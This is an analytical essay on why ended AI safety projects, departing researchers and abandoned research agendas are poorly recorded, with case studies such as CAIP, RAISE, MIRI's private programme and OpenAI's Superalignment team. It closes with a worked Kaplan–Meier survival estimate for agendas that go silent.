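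Another participant pointed out that choosing the best grant on offer is different from measuring what a programme achieved. A funder may reasonably renew a grant because the alternatives look worse, or because the staff are talented, without knowing how the programme's graduates would have fared without it. An internal investigation could therefore be excellent for its purpose without measuring counterfactual impact. Outsiders cannot check whether the MATS studies measured it.

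Renewals are a poor public clue to a funder's private opinion of a grant. Davis reported that Open Philanthropy had renewed its support for three organisations whose check-ins had produced no major updates, so a renewal does not prove success. The end of funding does not prove failure either, since two participating farms secured 59 more visas after the funder stopped supporting the programme for Haitian farmers. Davis suggested that the money might have stopped too soon, or that the essential work was already complete.

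Funders also hold predictions that would be better evidence than recollections. Under the 2018 policy, investigators considering a renewal score the predictions they made in the original grant, and Berger says that grantmaking staff still record and track predictions about the core outcomes of grants they approve. LTFF managers have rated applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average rating passed a threshold, which by the managers' account rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. With records like these, someone could compare the chances grantmakers gave their projects with the share that succeeded, as Guy Raveh proposed. But if investigators score predictions only at renewal, the comparison will miss most of the people who don't reapply.

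### The case for privacy

The best reason to keep check-ins private is probably that it lets grantees be candid. A grantee who knows a call will stay confidential can admit that a project has stalled or that two colleagues have fallen out. If the funder published its notes, grantees would tell it less, and both the public and private records would get worse.

Harm to individuals is also a serious concern, particularly at the LTFF, where many grants go to one person. A public verdict that someone wasted a year's funding could hurt their job prospects long after they had learned from it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran EA Funds in its early years, gave a similar reason for publishing few evaluations of its own programmes. It told the anonymous critic that the most important findings often involve judgements about individuals or sensitive situations, and that it prioritised openness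 with its board and major funders. Some policy work also depends on discretion. An LTFF manager said with regret in 2024 that the fund's notable advocacy grants were private, so some of the work the public cannot see may reflect well on the fund.

Of the objections, staff time is the easiest to estimate in dollars. In the 2024 discussion, one forum user proposed spending 2 per cent of grant money on outside evaluation. By their rough estimate, a fund giving $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to assess three years of grants, enough to pay a competent person for four to six months. At the LTFF's average grant size of about $40,000, that fund would make about 75 grants in three years, leaving about $800 to evaluate each. That might pay for someone to find out whether the work took place, what came of it, and where the grantee is now, but it would not pay for a study of counterfactual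 impact.

These reasons apply most strongly to details about named people and much less to totals. Without naming anyone, a funder could publish how many of a given year's grants met their stated objectives, how many did not, and how many had unknown outcomes. Readers might still guess who had failed if there were only ten grants, but not if there were 200, unless the funder broke the figures down finely. Staff who knew that outsiders would see the totals might set objectives that were easy to meet. An outside evaluator could reduce that risk by reading the original applications and grading a random sample of the grants under a promise of confidentiality.

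## How closed projects and departing people drop out of the record

When a funder keeps its opinion of a grant private, the people who ran the project are often the only ones who can tell outsiders why it ended. Some of them publish post-mortems. AI safety now has enough post-mortems to compare, but they can't be used to estimate how often projects fail, because the people who write them are such an unusual group.

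### Six accounts of projects that went wrong

The table covers five organisations that stopped work and one short research programme that went badly.

| Project | What it tried | Time and money | Reasons its people gave | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP), closed 2025 | Lobbying the US Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI | Two years; budget unknown | No more funding, hiring mistakes, funders' caution about advocacy | 406 meetings with congressional staff; edits to three draft bills |
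| Arkose, closed 2025 | One-to-one calls to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in safety research | Calls from December 2023 to June 2025; budget unknown | No more funding | Survey answers from 52% of the 311 people called |
| AI Safety Support (AISS), closed July 2023 | Advice, coaching and administrative help for people entering the field | $425,000 from three funders by July 2022 | No more funding, burnout | None |
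| Coordinal Research, stopped 2026 | Software to carry out safety experiments automatically | About 18 months; $125,000 from investors | Too many jobs for one person, constant fundraising, competition from AI companies | Benchmark scores |
| RAISE, stopped June 2019 | An online course in AI safety | About two years; at first, enough money for one low-paid worker | Two funders said no; the founder was tired and had come to doubt the project's importance | None |
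| "Ambitious alignment" programme | Up to five weeks of work on the hardest part of making AI safe | Budget unknown | Poor planning | 298 applicants, about 15 participants |

Arkose came closest to measuring its effect on the people it served. Its staff reported that 78 per cent of the professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but that figure covers only the 52 per cent who gave feedback. The figure for all 311 people could be anywhere from 41 per cent, if the call accelerated none of those who gave no feedback, to 89 per cent, if it accelerated all of them. Respondents answered immediately after the call, before they could have changed jobs or published anything as a result.

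A former CAIP employee who wrote about its closure admitted that nobody really knows what impact it had. Its 406 meetings, and eight briefings that reached more than 150 congressional staff, are measures of effort. Congressional offices also accepted CAIP's changes to three draft bills, one of which gave a safety office wider powers. This is better evidence of impact, but the employee did not say whether any of the bills became law.

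Coordinal's founder tested its software on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The average score, calculated after the founder removed outliers, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 over a month and about $30,000 of computing. By the time of the post-mortem, newer models were matching or beating those scores without Coordinal's software.

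*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a programme that struggled for reasons unrelated to money. The organiser promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants but found nobody else who could write it. Custom software for reviewing applications took several days to fix, the study guides were much harder to write than expected, and the programme started two weeks late. About 15 people took part, or 5 per cent of those who applied, but this isn't a drop-out rate because the organiser would have turned some applicants down. The organiser has since recruited more technical help and is planning another round, so the programme is a censored case, meaning its final outcome isn't yet known, although the organiser calls it a failure.

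### What a lack of money explains

In all five closures, funding ran out or a funder refused to provide more. That tells an outsider very little about the work. A funder may withdraw because a project is going badly, but it may also be short of money itself, in which case the loss may have nothing to do with the project's quality.

AISS seems to have closed at least partly because a funder was short of money. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* page lists $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, and $25,000 from EA Funds. AISS later applied to the LTFF and ran out of money while waiting for an answer. A few days after announcing the closure, its founder learned that the LTFF had delayed because its own funds were low, and that it would already have rejected an application below its usual standard. A private donor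 who could have paid for a year of AISS's work had held back, thinking that the LTFF must have concerns about the organisation.

This is the founder's account, and the LTFF might describe the delay differently. The founder also admitted that they were burned out and didn't want to take AISS through another round of fundraising, even if this one succeeded. Another person in the same discussion believed the closure was entirely due to money. Anyone coding closures by cause would have to choose between these explanations.

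When the LTFF and a research organisation declined to support RAISE, its founder asked what version of the course they would fund. They replied that they agreed with its aim but did not think the course itself was coming together. In September 2019, Leong's *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* (2019) drew further opinions from people in the field. Habryka thought the team lacked research experience and the technical background it was trying to teach. Larks, who had kept notes from the time, had considered the team inexperienced for such a difficult project and its plans poorly calibrated. PeterMcCluskey objected to the goal because he expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who ask new questions, a skill that is hard to teach.

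Larks's notes deserve extra weight because they were written before the closure, so knowledge of the result could not have coloured them. The replies were also useful because nobody would have written them without being asked. Leong also wrote that RAISE had closed because its attempt at a study showed no significant improvement. The founder's post-mortem mentions no such study, so readers would attribute the closure to different causes depending on which account they saw.

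The founder's explanation changed as well. In 2019 the lessons were mostly about starting with more money, contacts and expertise, and about not relying on volunteers, since more than 80 had signed up but few had worked consistently. In November 2021 the founder added a note about a newer course, the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, which seemed likely to succeed. Its organisers had used existing reading material, while RAISE had tried to write its own. The founder now thought this difference mattered more than money or seniority, and was baffled that nobody around RAISE had thought of using existing material. A post-mortem written within months of a closure can't include comparisons with later projects, so its list of causes should count as provisional.

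Coordinal's founder had largely given up before being refused funding. By early 2026 the founder was burned out and had resolved to stop unless someone paid for the work. In April, Coefficient Giving turned down a request for $1 million, citing too little research experience, according to the founder. AI companies were also releasing tools that did much of what Coordinal had built. Søren Elverlin had met a similar problem with a startup that planned to automate companies' business processes in exchange for data useful to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*, he blamed rapid progress in language models and the general difficulty of startups. Founders have an obvious reason to prefer causes outside their control, but rapid AI progress is easy to believe as a cause when two teams working years apart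 both describe it.

Nobody outside the funders can say which kind of case Arkose was. The organization applied to every major funder of such work and several minor ones, but received little feedback, and often none. Its staff guessed that funders feared clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off AI safety.

### Bias against advocacy, or a badly run organisation?

The former CAIP employee argued that funders set too high a standard for advocacy. The employee roughly estimated that less than 2 per cent of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, and was 90 per cent confident that the true share of funding, including private grants and individual donors, was between 1 and 15 per cent. CAIP's executive director had estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate. The employee also counted more than ten fellowships that train researchers and none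 that leads directly into advocacy. Major funders, the employee found, employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

Advocates' small share of the funding doesn't establish bias. If they submitted 3 per cent of the requests, unbiased grantmakers might give them 3 per cent of the money. A fair test would compare the acceptance rates of advocacy and research proposals of similar quality, which requires the funders' lists of rejected applicants. Tax law also accounts for some of the gap. US donors can't deduct gifts to organisations that exist mainly to lobby, and many foundations can't fund them. The employee estimated that such rules make about 38 per cent of American giving unavailable to them.

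CAIP also made mistakes that would worry any funder. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. The employee started writing believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but gave CAIP's own failings more weight after talking to several people who knew the funding world. This admission is more persuasive than the estimates because it weakened the employee's appeal to readers to fund advocacy groups and start a successor to CAIP.

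Funders also do not seem to have refused to support advocacy in general. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP itself. Funders may still have held advocacy groups to a higher standard. The employee thought some extra caution was reasonable, since clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan, and objected only to how high the standard had become. If advocacy did face a higher standard, the two explanations are compatible, because a research group that made the same hiring mistakes might have kept its funding. Only the funders know whether this happened, and the people who told the employee about CAIP's failings are anonymous.

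### Who gets to write a post-mortem

People whose salaries have just stopped tend to lack the time to write a frank account of a failure. AISS's founder posted a few paragraphs because a longer explanation would probably never have been written. Most of what outsiders know about the closure comes from the founder's answers to readers' questions below the post. RAISE's founder was better placed, having started a job at a Dutch bank two weeks earlier, and no longer depended on anyone in AI safety for income.

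People who write post-mortems also need a reputation that can withstand admitting failure, and they have other people's reputations to consider. Coordinal's founder showed the post-mortem to two former co-founders before publishing it and said almost nothing about why they had parted. The research organisation that stopped funding RAISE asked the founder not to name it. These courtesies make publishing easier, but they remove much of what readers need to judge whether the people or the plan was at fault. Someone who fell out badly with colleagues, or who hopes to apply to the same funder again, has good reason to publish nothing.

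People who write openly about closing a project are sometimes praised for it. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, by a forum user writing under an alternative account, questions whether effective altruists have become too ready to praise people for quitting. Its example is the Center for Effective Aid Policy, which worked outside AI and whose closure announcement received 538 karma, the points EA Forum readers award to posts. Coordinal's post-mortem had 19 points and no comments at last count. Praise on the scale the Center received may encourage more people to write about closures, but a founder can't count on receiving it.

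Some authors want something from their readers, which makes it easier to say that a good idea lacked money or planning than that the idea was poor. CAIP's former employee wanted donors and a successor organisation, Arkose's staff offered to advise anyone who wished to try similar outreach, and the organiser of the "ambitious alignment" programme needs applicants for the next round. But RAISE's founder did conclude that the course mattered less than it had seemed, and Coordinal's founder also came to doubt the original reasoning.

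The visibility formula applies to causes of closure as well as to successes. Suppose funders' decisions ended half of all closed projects, internal mistakes ended the other half, and founders in the first group were three times as likely to publish a post-mortem. Funders' decisions would then account for 75 per cent of the closures described in post-mortems. A count of the reasons given in post-mortems therefore reflects which founders write more than it reflects why projects end. The accounts are still useful as a source of possible causes to look for in a complete list of projects.

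### People who leave, and people who never got in

Individuals are harder to trace than organisations because they have no closing date. Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) gives an unusually complete account of one departure. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in southern Japan, far from the main research centres. He started in April 2016 as a research student and spent much of his first year looking for a job or internship in the field. He then worked part-time while writing software he hoped would impress employers, and applied unsuccessfully to the research group Ought. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds, including the LTFF, then turned him down, and in March 2020 he announced that he was leaving.

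Möhn blamed himself, saying that his results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, that he hadn't built relationships with people who could vouch for him, and that he had wasted time. Two weeks after publishing, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was seeking results and jobs before learning the basics of machine learning. By December he thought that doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area. Like RAISE's founder, he was still revising his explanation well after the event.

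A count based on grants would miss nearly all of these four years. The LTFF rejected him, so its list of grants would leave him out, and Christiano supported him as a private individual. The remaining record consists of some code, a few forum posts, and an account that he could easily have decided not to write.

Möhn returned in October 2020, when he began coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects. His profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* later mentions projects that "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, so he appears to have joined it. The founder of AISS started Ashgro, which handles administration for AI safety projects, around the time AISS closed. Möhn did not become an alignment researcher, so he counts as a success only if success includes still working to support the field several years on. A follow-up in the summer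 of 2020 would have missed his return.

Other people move on from failed projects in much the same way. Robert Miles lectured for RAISE and was part of Elverlin's startup, but he is far better known for his videos explaining AI safety. In reply to mariushobbhahn's forum question, atlasunshrugged described failing to launch a nonprofit to campaign for a tax on harmful activities. That work led to a job advising on policy in Congress, and atlasunshrugged still recommended trying something ambitious.

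Two others who answered had a harder time. The person who spent a year studying machine learning without getting a job had checked the plan with several people, including a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, which helps people find high-impact work. This person later suggested that others set a firm date for returning to the job market, ideally within four to six months, unless they had made progress that excited somebody. The developer who burned out working on recommender systems had a degree from a prestigious university and had interned at Google and at an AI safety centre in Berkeley. According to the developer, YouTube staff privately acknowledged the problem with disinformation but said they would do nothing about it. Good credentials and consulting experienced people about a plan evidently don't prevent this kind of failure, though two people are too few to show how common it is.

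Sometimes a project and the person running it stop at the same time. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes a tool for mapping policy research, which its creator froze after a funder turned down a request for money. The creator no longer had the energy to continue but published the unfinished work for others to use. Someone in the same position with less organized notes would probably have left no public record.

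### Projects that neither fail nor succeed

When a project closes, observers can record the date. A project that does moderately well can continue for years without anyone having to decide whether it was worthwhile. Jonas Vollmer considered such projects among the worst failures because they occupy talented people for much longer than a quick collapse would. His example was Raising for Effective Giving, his poker fundraising project.

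Raising for Effective Giving looked excellent by its own yearly measure. Four professional poker players founded the project in 2014, according to its EA Forum page. The *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* credits it and a smaller project with about $5.5 million in donations in 2018, most of it raised by the poker project. The two projects cost about $171,000, so they raised more than $30 for each dollar spent. The net gain was about $5 million after subtracting this cost and $375,000 for what the staff could have donated from well-paid jobs elsewhere.

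Vollmer compared the project with more ambitious fundraising. The poker industry was small, the project could not grow much, and other people had raised billions from entrepreneurs and the very rich. Its $25 million was small by comparison, and he thought he had failed to admit to himself that the results were mediocre. The reviewers had valued the staff's time at what the staff could have donated, while Vollmer valued it at what they might have raised by other means. By his measure, a project that netted $5 million was a loss if the same people could have raised $10 million a year elsewhere.

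Vollmer made this judgment in May 2022, however, when $25 million looked small partly because of expected future funding. FTX collapsed six months later, and much of that expected funding disappeared. Raising for Effective Giving may still have run for too long, but a reviewer in December 2022 would have had less reason to call its contribution minor.

Others shared Vollmer's view that projects had lasted too long. On its *Our mistakes* page, the Centre for Effective Altruism admits that it should have taken on fewer projects and "ended unsuccessful projects earlier". It adds that by claiming so many areas of work, it may have kept out groups that would have done the work better. Coordinal's founder saw a similar danger in small grants, which can keep people trying without giving them enough to finish.

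AI safety organisations that have stayed open without achieving much are harder to identify. A reply to the forum question *Failed EA orgs* suggested counting those that had operated for a long time without producing anything relevant to current or foreseeable technology, but named none. Researchers who expect future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones would reject that test. Organisations that survive can also gradually abandon lines of research. A count could avoid some of these disagreements by comparing each project's results with the goals in its first funding application, and by listing separately those that fell short but continued.

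### A directory of ended projects

In a reply to mariushobbhahn, James Ozden suggested a shared spreadsheet of projects people had attempted. It would be quick to fill in and would list who had tried each project, why they had stopped, and how to contact them if they agreed. Ozden often had ideas for projects and, seeing nothing like them in public, assumed that someone better qualified must have tried and failed, though he suspected this was usually untrue. He offered to set up a first version of the spreadsheet if others were interested.

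Ozden wanted to encourage people to start new projects, and his fields would be enough for that. A directory from which someone could work out a success rate would need more:

- the dates on which the project started and stopped, and the date of the latest check
- how much money it received and from whom
- its goal, in the words of an early document such as a grant application
- what it achieved against that goal, with "unknown" as a permitted answer
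- the reason for the end according to the team and, separately, according to the funder
- what the people did next

It would also have to include projects that succeeded or are still running, because a list of only failures, like a list of only successes, doesn't show how many projects there were in total.

The closest thing to a record of closed AI safety projects is probably the AISafety.com map that Robertson announced in *Map of AI Safety v2* (2025). It sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories and lists discontinued ones in a "graveyard" alongside them. The map is meant to help people navigate the field, and its entries for active groups give little more than a name, a category and a one-sentence description. Robertson does not mention recording why the discontinued projects ended or what they achieved. The first version dates from 2023, so groups that closed before then are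 the most likely to be missing.

Even keeping a list of who is active is difficult. On 25 March 2026 the map still listed Coordinal among research organisations, although its founder had decided weeks earlier to stop unless new money arrived. That entry was not exactly wrong, because Coefficient Giving had not yet turned Coordinal down. Nor was the entry for AISS, which the map listed as a resource almost three years after it closed because people were still using a page of links it had compiled.

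Other attempts depend on people coming forward. A LessWrong moderator was collecting post-mortems in 2019 to test a tagging system, and someone in *Failed EA orgs* pointed the person asking to a similar tag on the EA Forum. Such collections can contain only projects whose founders wrote something. *Announcing UnfinishedImpact* (De Ryck, 2024) presented a site where people could offer their abandoned projects to others, which also depends on their willingness to do so.

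A more systematic start would be to find out what became of every organisation on the 2023 version of the map. That would give a closure rate for a fixed set of organisations over a known period, including those that closed without writing anything. It would not show how many of the survivors were doing any good, and it would still miss nearly everyone in Möhn's position, because people who work alone on short grants rarely appear on a map of organisations.

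## How research agendas end without being counted as failures

A map of organisations also doesn't show what happens inside the ones that stay open. A research agenda, meaning a line of work shared by several projects with similar aims or methods, can end while the team behind it keeps its name, staff and funding. Nobody has to return money to investors or write to donors. The researchers start something else, leave their unfinished results in private documents, and can say, often truthfully, that the old work shaped the new.

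### MIRI's undisclosed programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) introduced it to donors as the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI. It also described MIRI's research on agent foundations, which looks for the right mathematical account of how agents learn and make decisions. By then, much of MIRI's effort had moved to other work. MIRI (2017) had announced in a fundraising post that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations.

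MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) outlined these directions and appealed for software engineers to join. Researchers would look for new low-level foundations for optimisation, try to find parts of cognition that people could see into clearly, and experiment on some specific alignment problems. Nate Soares, the executive director, later said he had hoped to find a practical basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains nearly all modern models. MIRI also decided to keep its results private by default, so outsiders could judge the programme only by what its leaders chose to report.

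In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the work, some moved to other experiments, and some left.

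Lack of money cannot explain this ending. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and had decided not to hold a winter fundraiser while its plans were unsettled. That decision probably made the admission easier for Soares, who was not asking readers for money.

Counting MIRI's publications would not have revealed the failure, because by that measure 2020 was a productive year. Its researchers published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true, and an overview of 11 proposals for building safe AI. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

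Nine days after Soares's verdict, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported in milder terms that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling back. Some readers were also unsure which work had ended. When one forum user described MIRI as giving up on its approach to agent foundations, someone replying for MIRI explained that the older agent foundations work was continuing and only the newer directions were shrinking. MIRI quoted Soares's original wording again in a 2024 strategy update, so the failure has stayed on the record. But most of the research is still private, and another team would not know which approaches to avoid.

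### Ought and the move to Elicit

Ought was a research nonprofit that its funders, including the LTFF, saw as an attempt to apply ideas from alignment research in real products. Its best-known idea was factored cognition, splitting a hard question into small pieces that separate people or models can answer, so a supervisor can check each step. Ought then built Elicit, an assistant that uses language models to help people with research.

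By late 2023 most of Ought's former staff were working at a new organisation, also named Elicit, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) with about $9 million. A list of AI safety agendas compiled that year recorded a spin-off or change of direction but described the details as unclear. Elicit said its work would still make AI safer by helping people in AI governance and alignment to reason better, and by showing developers how to supervise the steps a model takes and not only its final answer.

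The next year's list, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), repeated both reasons but gave no publications, staff numbers or funding for Elicit. In the 2025 edition, Elicit did not have its own entry among the active agendas. A count of organisations would record a nonprofit that successfully produced a company. To judge the agenda, though, a reader would need to know whether alignment researchers reason better because of Elicit, and whether AI developers learned from Ought to supervise a model's reasoning or would have done so anyway. The published entries contain no evidence on either point.

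Factored cognition may have done better as an idea than as a research agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* asks whether OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, was "the revenge of factored cognition". If so, the idea became important mainly by making models more capable, and it would be odd to count that as the success Ought's safety funders had in mind. No one had to announce that an alignment project had ended, and its founders might say it never did.

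### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human-level ability, which could then help to align more powerful systems. The 2023 list valued that computing power at around $100 million and gave a guess of about 30 people working on the agenda, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

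The team published work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. For 2024, the reviewers listed one output under the automated researcher agenda, on training models to give answers a weaker model can verify. OpenAI disbanded the team that year.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the OpenAI Superalignment Team in its "Graveyard" section as having ended in name only. A reader asked whether the team itself had also ended. The reader understood from press coverage that OpenAI had dissolved it completely, that its central people had left, and that Leike had accused the company of providing less computing power than promised even before then. One of the reviewers replied that relevant work continued under OpenAI's Alignment Science team, with some of the same people,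 and that others in the field were also pursuing the agenda. The reader then agreed that the agenda was still alive.

The research topic survived, but one company's commitment to a particular team did not. The 2025 reviewers found no named successor at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda there, although one of its researchers had offered personal views. They listed Leike among Anthropic's staff and gave weak-to-strong generalisation its own entry, with four outputs. Someone asking whether the topic was worth studying could count this as survival, but someone asking whether companies keep their safety promises should count it as a failure, whatever became of the topic.

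### The shallow reviews as a rough census

The lists that help trace these cases are the closest thing the field has to a census of research agendas. The first edition appeared in 2023, and the third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), is a project of the consultancy Arb Research, with funding from Coefficient Giving. The lists cover technical work and leave out most policy and advocacy. The reviewers say they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, were not specialists in most of the topics, and used only public information.

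All three editions record some ended agendas. In 2023 the compilers put them in a separate post, *Appendices to the live agendas*, which lists 17 ideas that seemed dead. In 2024 they separated two agendas without public results that year from those known to be inactive. The inactive group included the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and MIRI's agent foundations team, some of whose members had continued to work on alignment elsewhere. Arb Research kept the same division in 2025. None of these lists systematically explains why each agenda ended.

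Following a whole section of the 2023 list helps show how complete the record is. The section on understanding agency, which covers what an agent is and how one behaves, had eight entries.

| Agenda in 2023 | 2024 edition | Active agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal foundations: describing agents with causal models | Listed | No entry of its own |
| Hierarchical agency: how smaller agents make up larger ones | Listed | No entry of its own, but its lead researcher appears under work on multiple AIs |
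| "Sharp left turn" group: general properties of goal-seeking systems | Missing | No entry |
| Shard theory: treating an agent's values as a collection of separate influences | Listed, now as a more experimental agenda | No entry of its own |
| Boundaries: the separation between an agent and its surroundings | Listed | No entry |
| Disempowerment: formal definitions of gaining and losing power | Missing | No entry |
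| Performative prediction: removing a predictor's incentive to influence events | Missing | No entry |
| Understanding optimisation: measuring how strongly a system optimises | Listed | No entry of its own, but agent foundations covers the topic |

The 2024 reviewers began with the previous year's list and intended to move agendas without public results to a separate section. Yet the three missing agendas appear neither there nor in the graveyard. Each had one or two people working on it, and together they had received about $363,000, so the smallest agendas seem to be the easiest to lose track of. The "sharp left turn" group had published a post-mortem by the time of the 2023 edition, so its ending was public.

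Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, fared better. All six of its 2023 entries were still listed in 2024, and four were recognisable in 2025. The other two were named after organisations, EleutherAI and Leap. Between editions the reviewers had reorganised their list around types of solution and less around particular people, so the work in these two entries may have continued even though their names were dropped.

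Across both sections, 11 of the 14 agendas were still listed after one year and four after two. Two-year survival would be 29 per cent if every agenda that left the active list had ended, and 93 per cent if all but the "sharp left turn" group had continued under other headings. Two sections are a small sample, but a larger one would leave the same uncertainty about which agendas ended, because the reviewers split and merged entries each year and describe the 2025 categories as specific to that year.

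Some agendas also go missing by mistake. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts in the hope of building something similar into AI, had an entry in 2023 but was left out of the 2024 edition until he mentioned it in a comment and the reviewers restored him. In 2025 his work appeared under a new name, "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Another researcher, Alex Altair, reported in the 2024 comments that his project had a new name, which he had not yet published. Corrections like these depend on the researcher reading the list and caring enough to write, and someone who has given up is less likely to do either.

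The reviews have grown longer, but that is not evidence that more agendas succeed. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the reviewers searched harder. One person told the reviewers not to publish the 2024 edition because its length could fool people into thinking the field had made great progress. They published it with a warning that activity is not the same as progress.

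The census also starts late. The 2023 edition covered agendas active at the time, and its compiler remarked that almost all the live agendas had changed in the five years since he entered the field. Earlier overviews, such as *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* from 2022, could supply some that had already ended.

### Agendas that come back

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, developed two variants, one of which he called market making.

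Both debate and market making were in the 2023 graveyard. *Appendices to the live agendas* noted that debate now went by other names, including "critiques", in which one model points out flaws in another's answer. Work on debate was still continuing, since the main list for the same year included a new paper on using it to supervise unreliable experts. The 2024 edition listed several more debate papers, from Google DeepMind and others. By 2025 debate had its own entry with six outputs, while market making had made no comparable return.

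The revival of debate was partly a change of label. More than half of the 17 ideas in the 2023 graveyard were listed with a successor or related work that was still going on. It would be badly wrong to count all 17 as failures, though it would also be generous to treat every successor as proof that the original idea worked. Six papers show that people find debate worth studying, but not that it can keep a powerful system honest.

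Another agenda, externalised reasoning oversight, had little to show publicly at first and then grew much larger. It aimed to make language models reason in plain language so that people could read the reasoning and catch bad intentions. Anthropic's work under that name was one of only two entries on the 2024 list of agendas without public results. In 2025 Arb Research listed 17 outputs on chain-of-thought monitoring, which applies much the same idea to the reasoning that models now write before they answer. The first widely used reasoning models had arrived in September 2024, and the likeliest explanation for the growth is that they made the proposal practical. Someone who judged the agenda at the end of 2024 would have recorded a failure just before the idea became popular.

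A useful census would therefore give each agenda a permanent label and record when its researchers rename it, merge it with another or restart it. It would also record what happened to the original team separately from what happened to the idea. The two may differ for market making and debate, and a funder deciding whom to support next needs to know both.

### What changes in funding reveal

Grant records may help fill the gaps, since a funder that stops paying for a topic has presumably lost interest in it. In 2024 an outsider spent a few hours sorting the AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by topic. Of the $28 million in technical grants recorded for that year, 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Most of that money came from a single call for proposals.

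Technical grants outside evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024, a drop of 83 per cent in two years. The outsider classified most grants by their titles alone and expected some errors. The database also left out money from many other donors, and 2024 was not over. Coefficient Giving's later total for that year was $46 million. Even if none of the extra $18 million went to evaluations, other technical work would have received about $27 million, less than half of the 2022 figure. The shift was probably real, but smaller than it first appeared.

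It is much harder to say what the shift implies about the agendas that lost money. Berger said past technical grants had disappointed, which suggests that some of the decline reflected a judgement about results, but he also blamed trouble with hiring. Interpretability research continued even though it was among the topics sharing the reduced funds. The 2024 review listed AI companies among the funders of interpretability, and the 2025 review listed 44 outputs for just one branch of it, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled in 2025, so an agenda that received no money in 2024 may only have had to wait a year. Arb Research stopped collecting funding figures in 2025, so tracking how money moves between agendas will require the funders' own records.

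### Estimating survival when some agendas go silent

The bounds for unknown outcomes treat every lost agenda the same, whether it disappeared after a month or after five years. The Kaplan–Meier survival estimator takes into account how long each agenda was known to be active. It is a standard method in medical research, where patients often leave a study before it ends.

Suppose that a reviewer follows 10 agendas for two years. Two end in the first year, so the chance of surviving that year is 8 out of 10. One of the remaining eight then drops out of view, which leaves seven that the reviewer can still follow. Two of those seven end in the second year, so the chance of surviving the second year, for an agenda that reached it, is 5 out of 7. Multiplying the two gives the chance of lasting both years:

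8/10 × 5/7 = 57 per cent

If n agendas are under observation at the start of a period and d of them end during it, the share surviving that period is 1 − d/n. The reviewer multiplies the shares for all the periods together. The lost agenda is a censored case, so it counts in the first year, when the reviewer knew it was active, and drops out of the calculation afterwards.

The method assumes that agendas the reviewer has lost track of are as likely to end as those still in view. This hardly matters when one agenda out of 10 is lost, because the true two-year survival rate is 50 per cent if it ended and 60 per cent if it continued. It matters a great deal when many are lost. Suppose that 20 of 100 agendas end in the first year and the reviewer then loses track of 40 more. Of the 40 still in view, 10 end in the second year. The estimated two-year survival rate is 80 per cent times 75 per cent,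 or 60 per cent. If half of the lost agendas also ended in the second year, twice the rate among those in view, the true rate would be 50 per cent. If all of them ended, it would be 30 per cent.

In AI safety, silent agendas probably end more often than visible ones, because researchers whose work has stalled have less to publish and less reason to correct a reviewer who leaves them out. Some agendas are silent for other reasons. MIRI kept its programme private from the start, when its leaders were hopeful, and AI companies keep work secret for commercial reasons. A reviewer could group silent agendas by the likely cause of their silence and estimate how often those in each group have ended, but would still be guessing about the ones that went quiet for no obvious reason.

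The calculation also treats all endings alike, whether a programme's own leaders judged it a failure, as MIRI's did, or a project stopped because it had answered its question. A reviewer should therefore record the kind of ending as well as the date.

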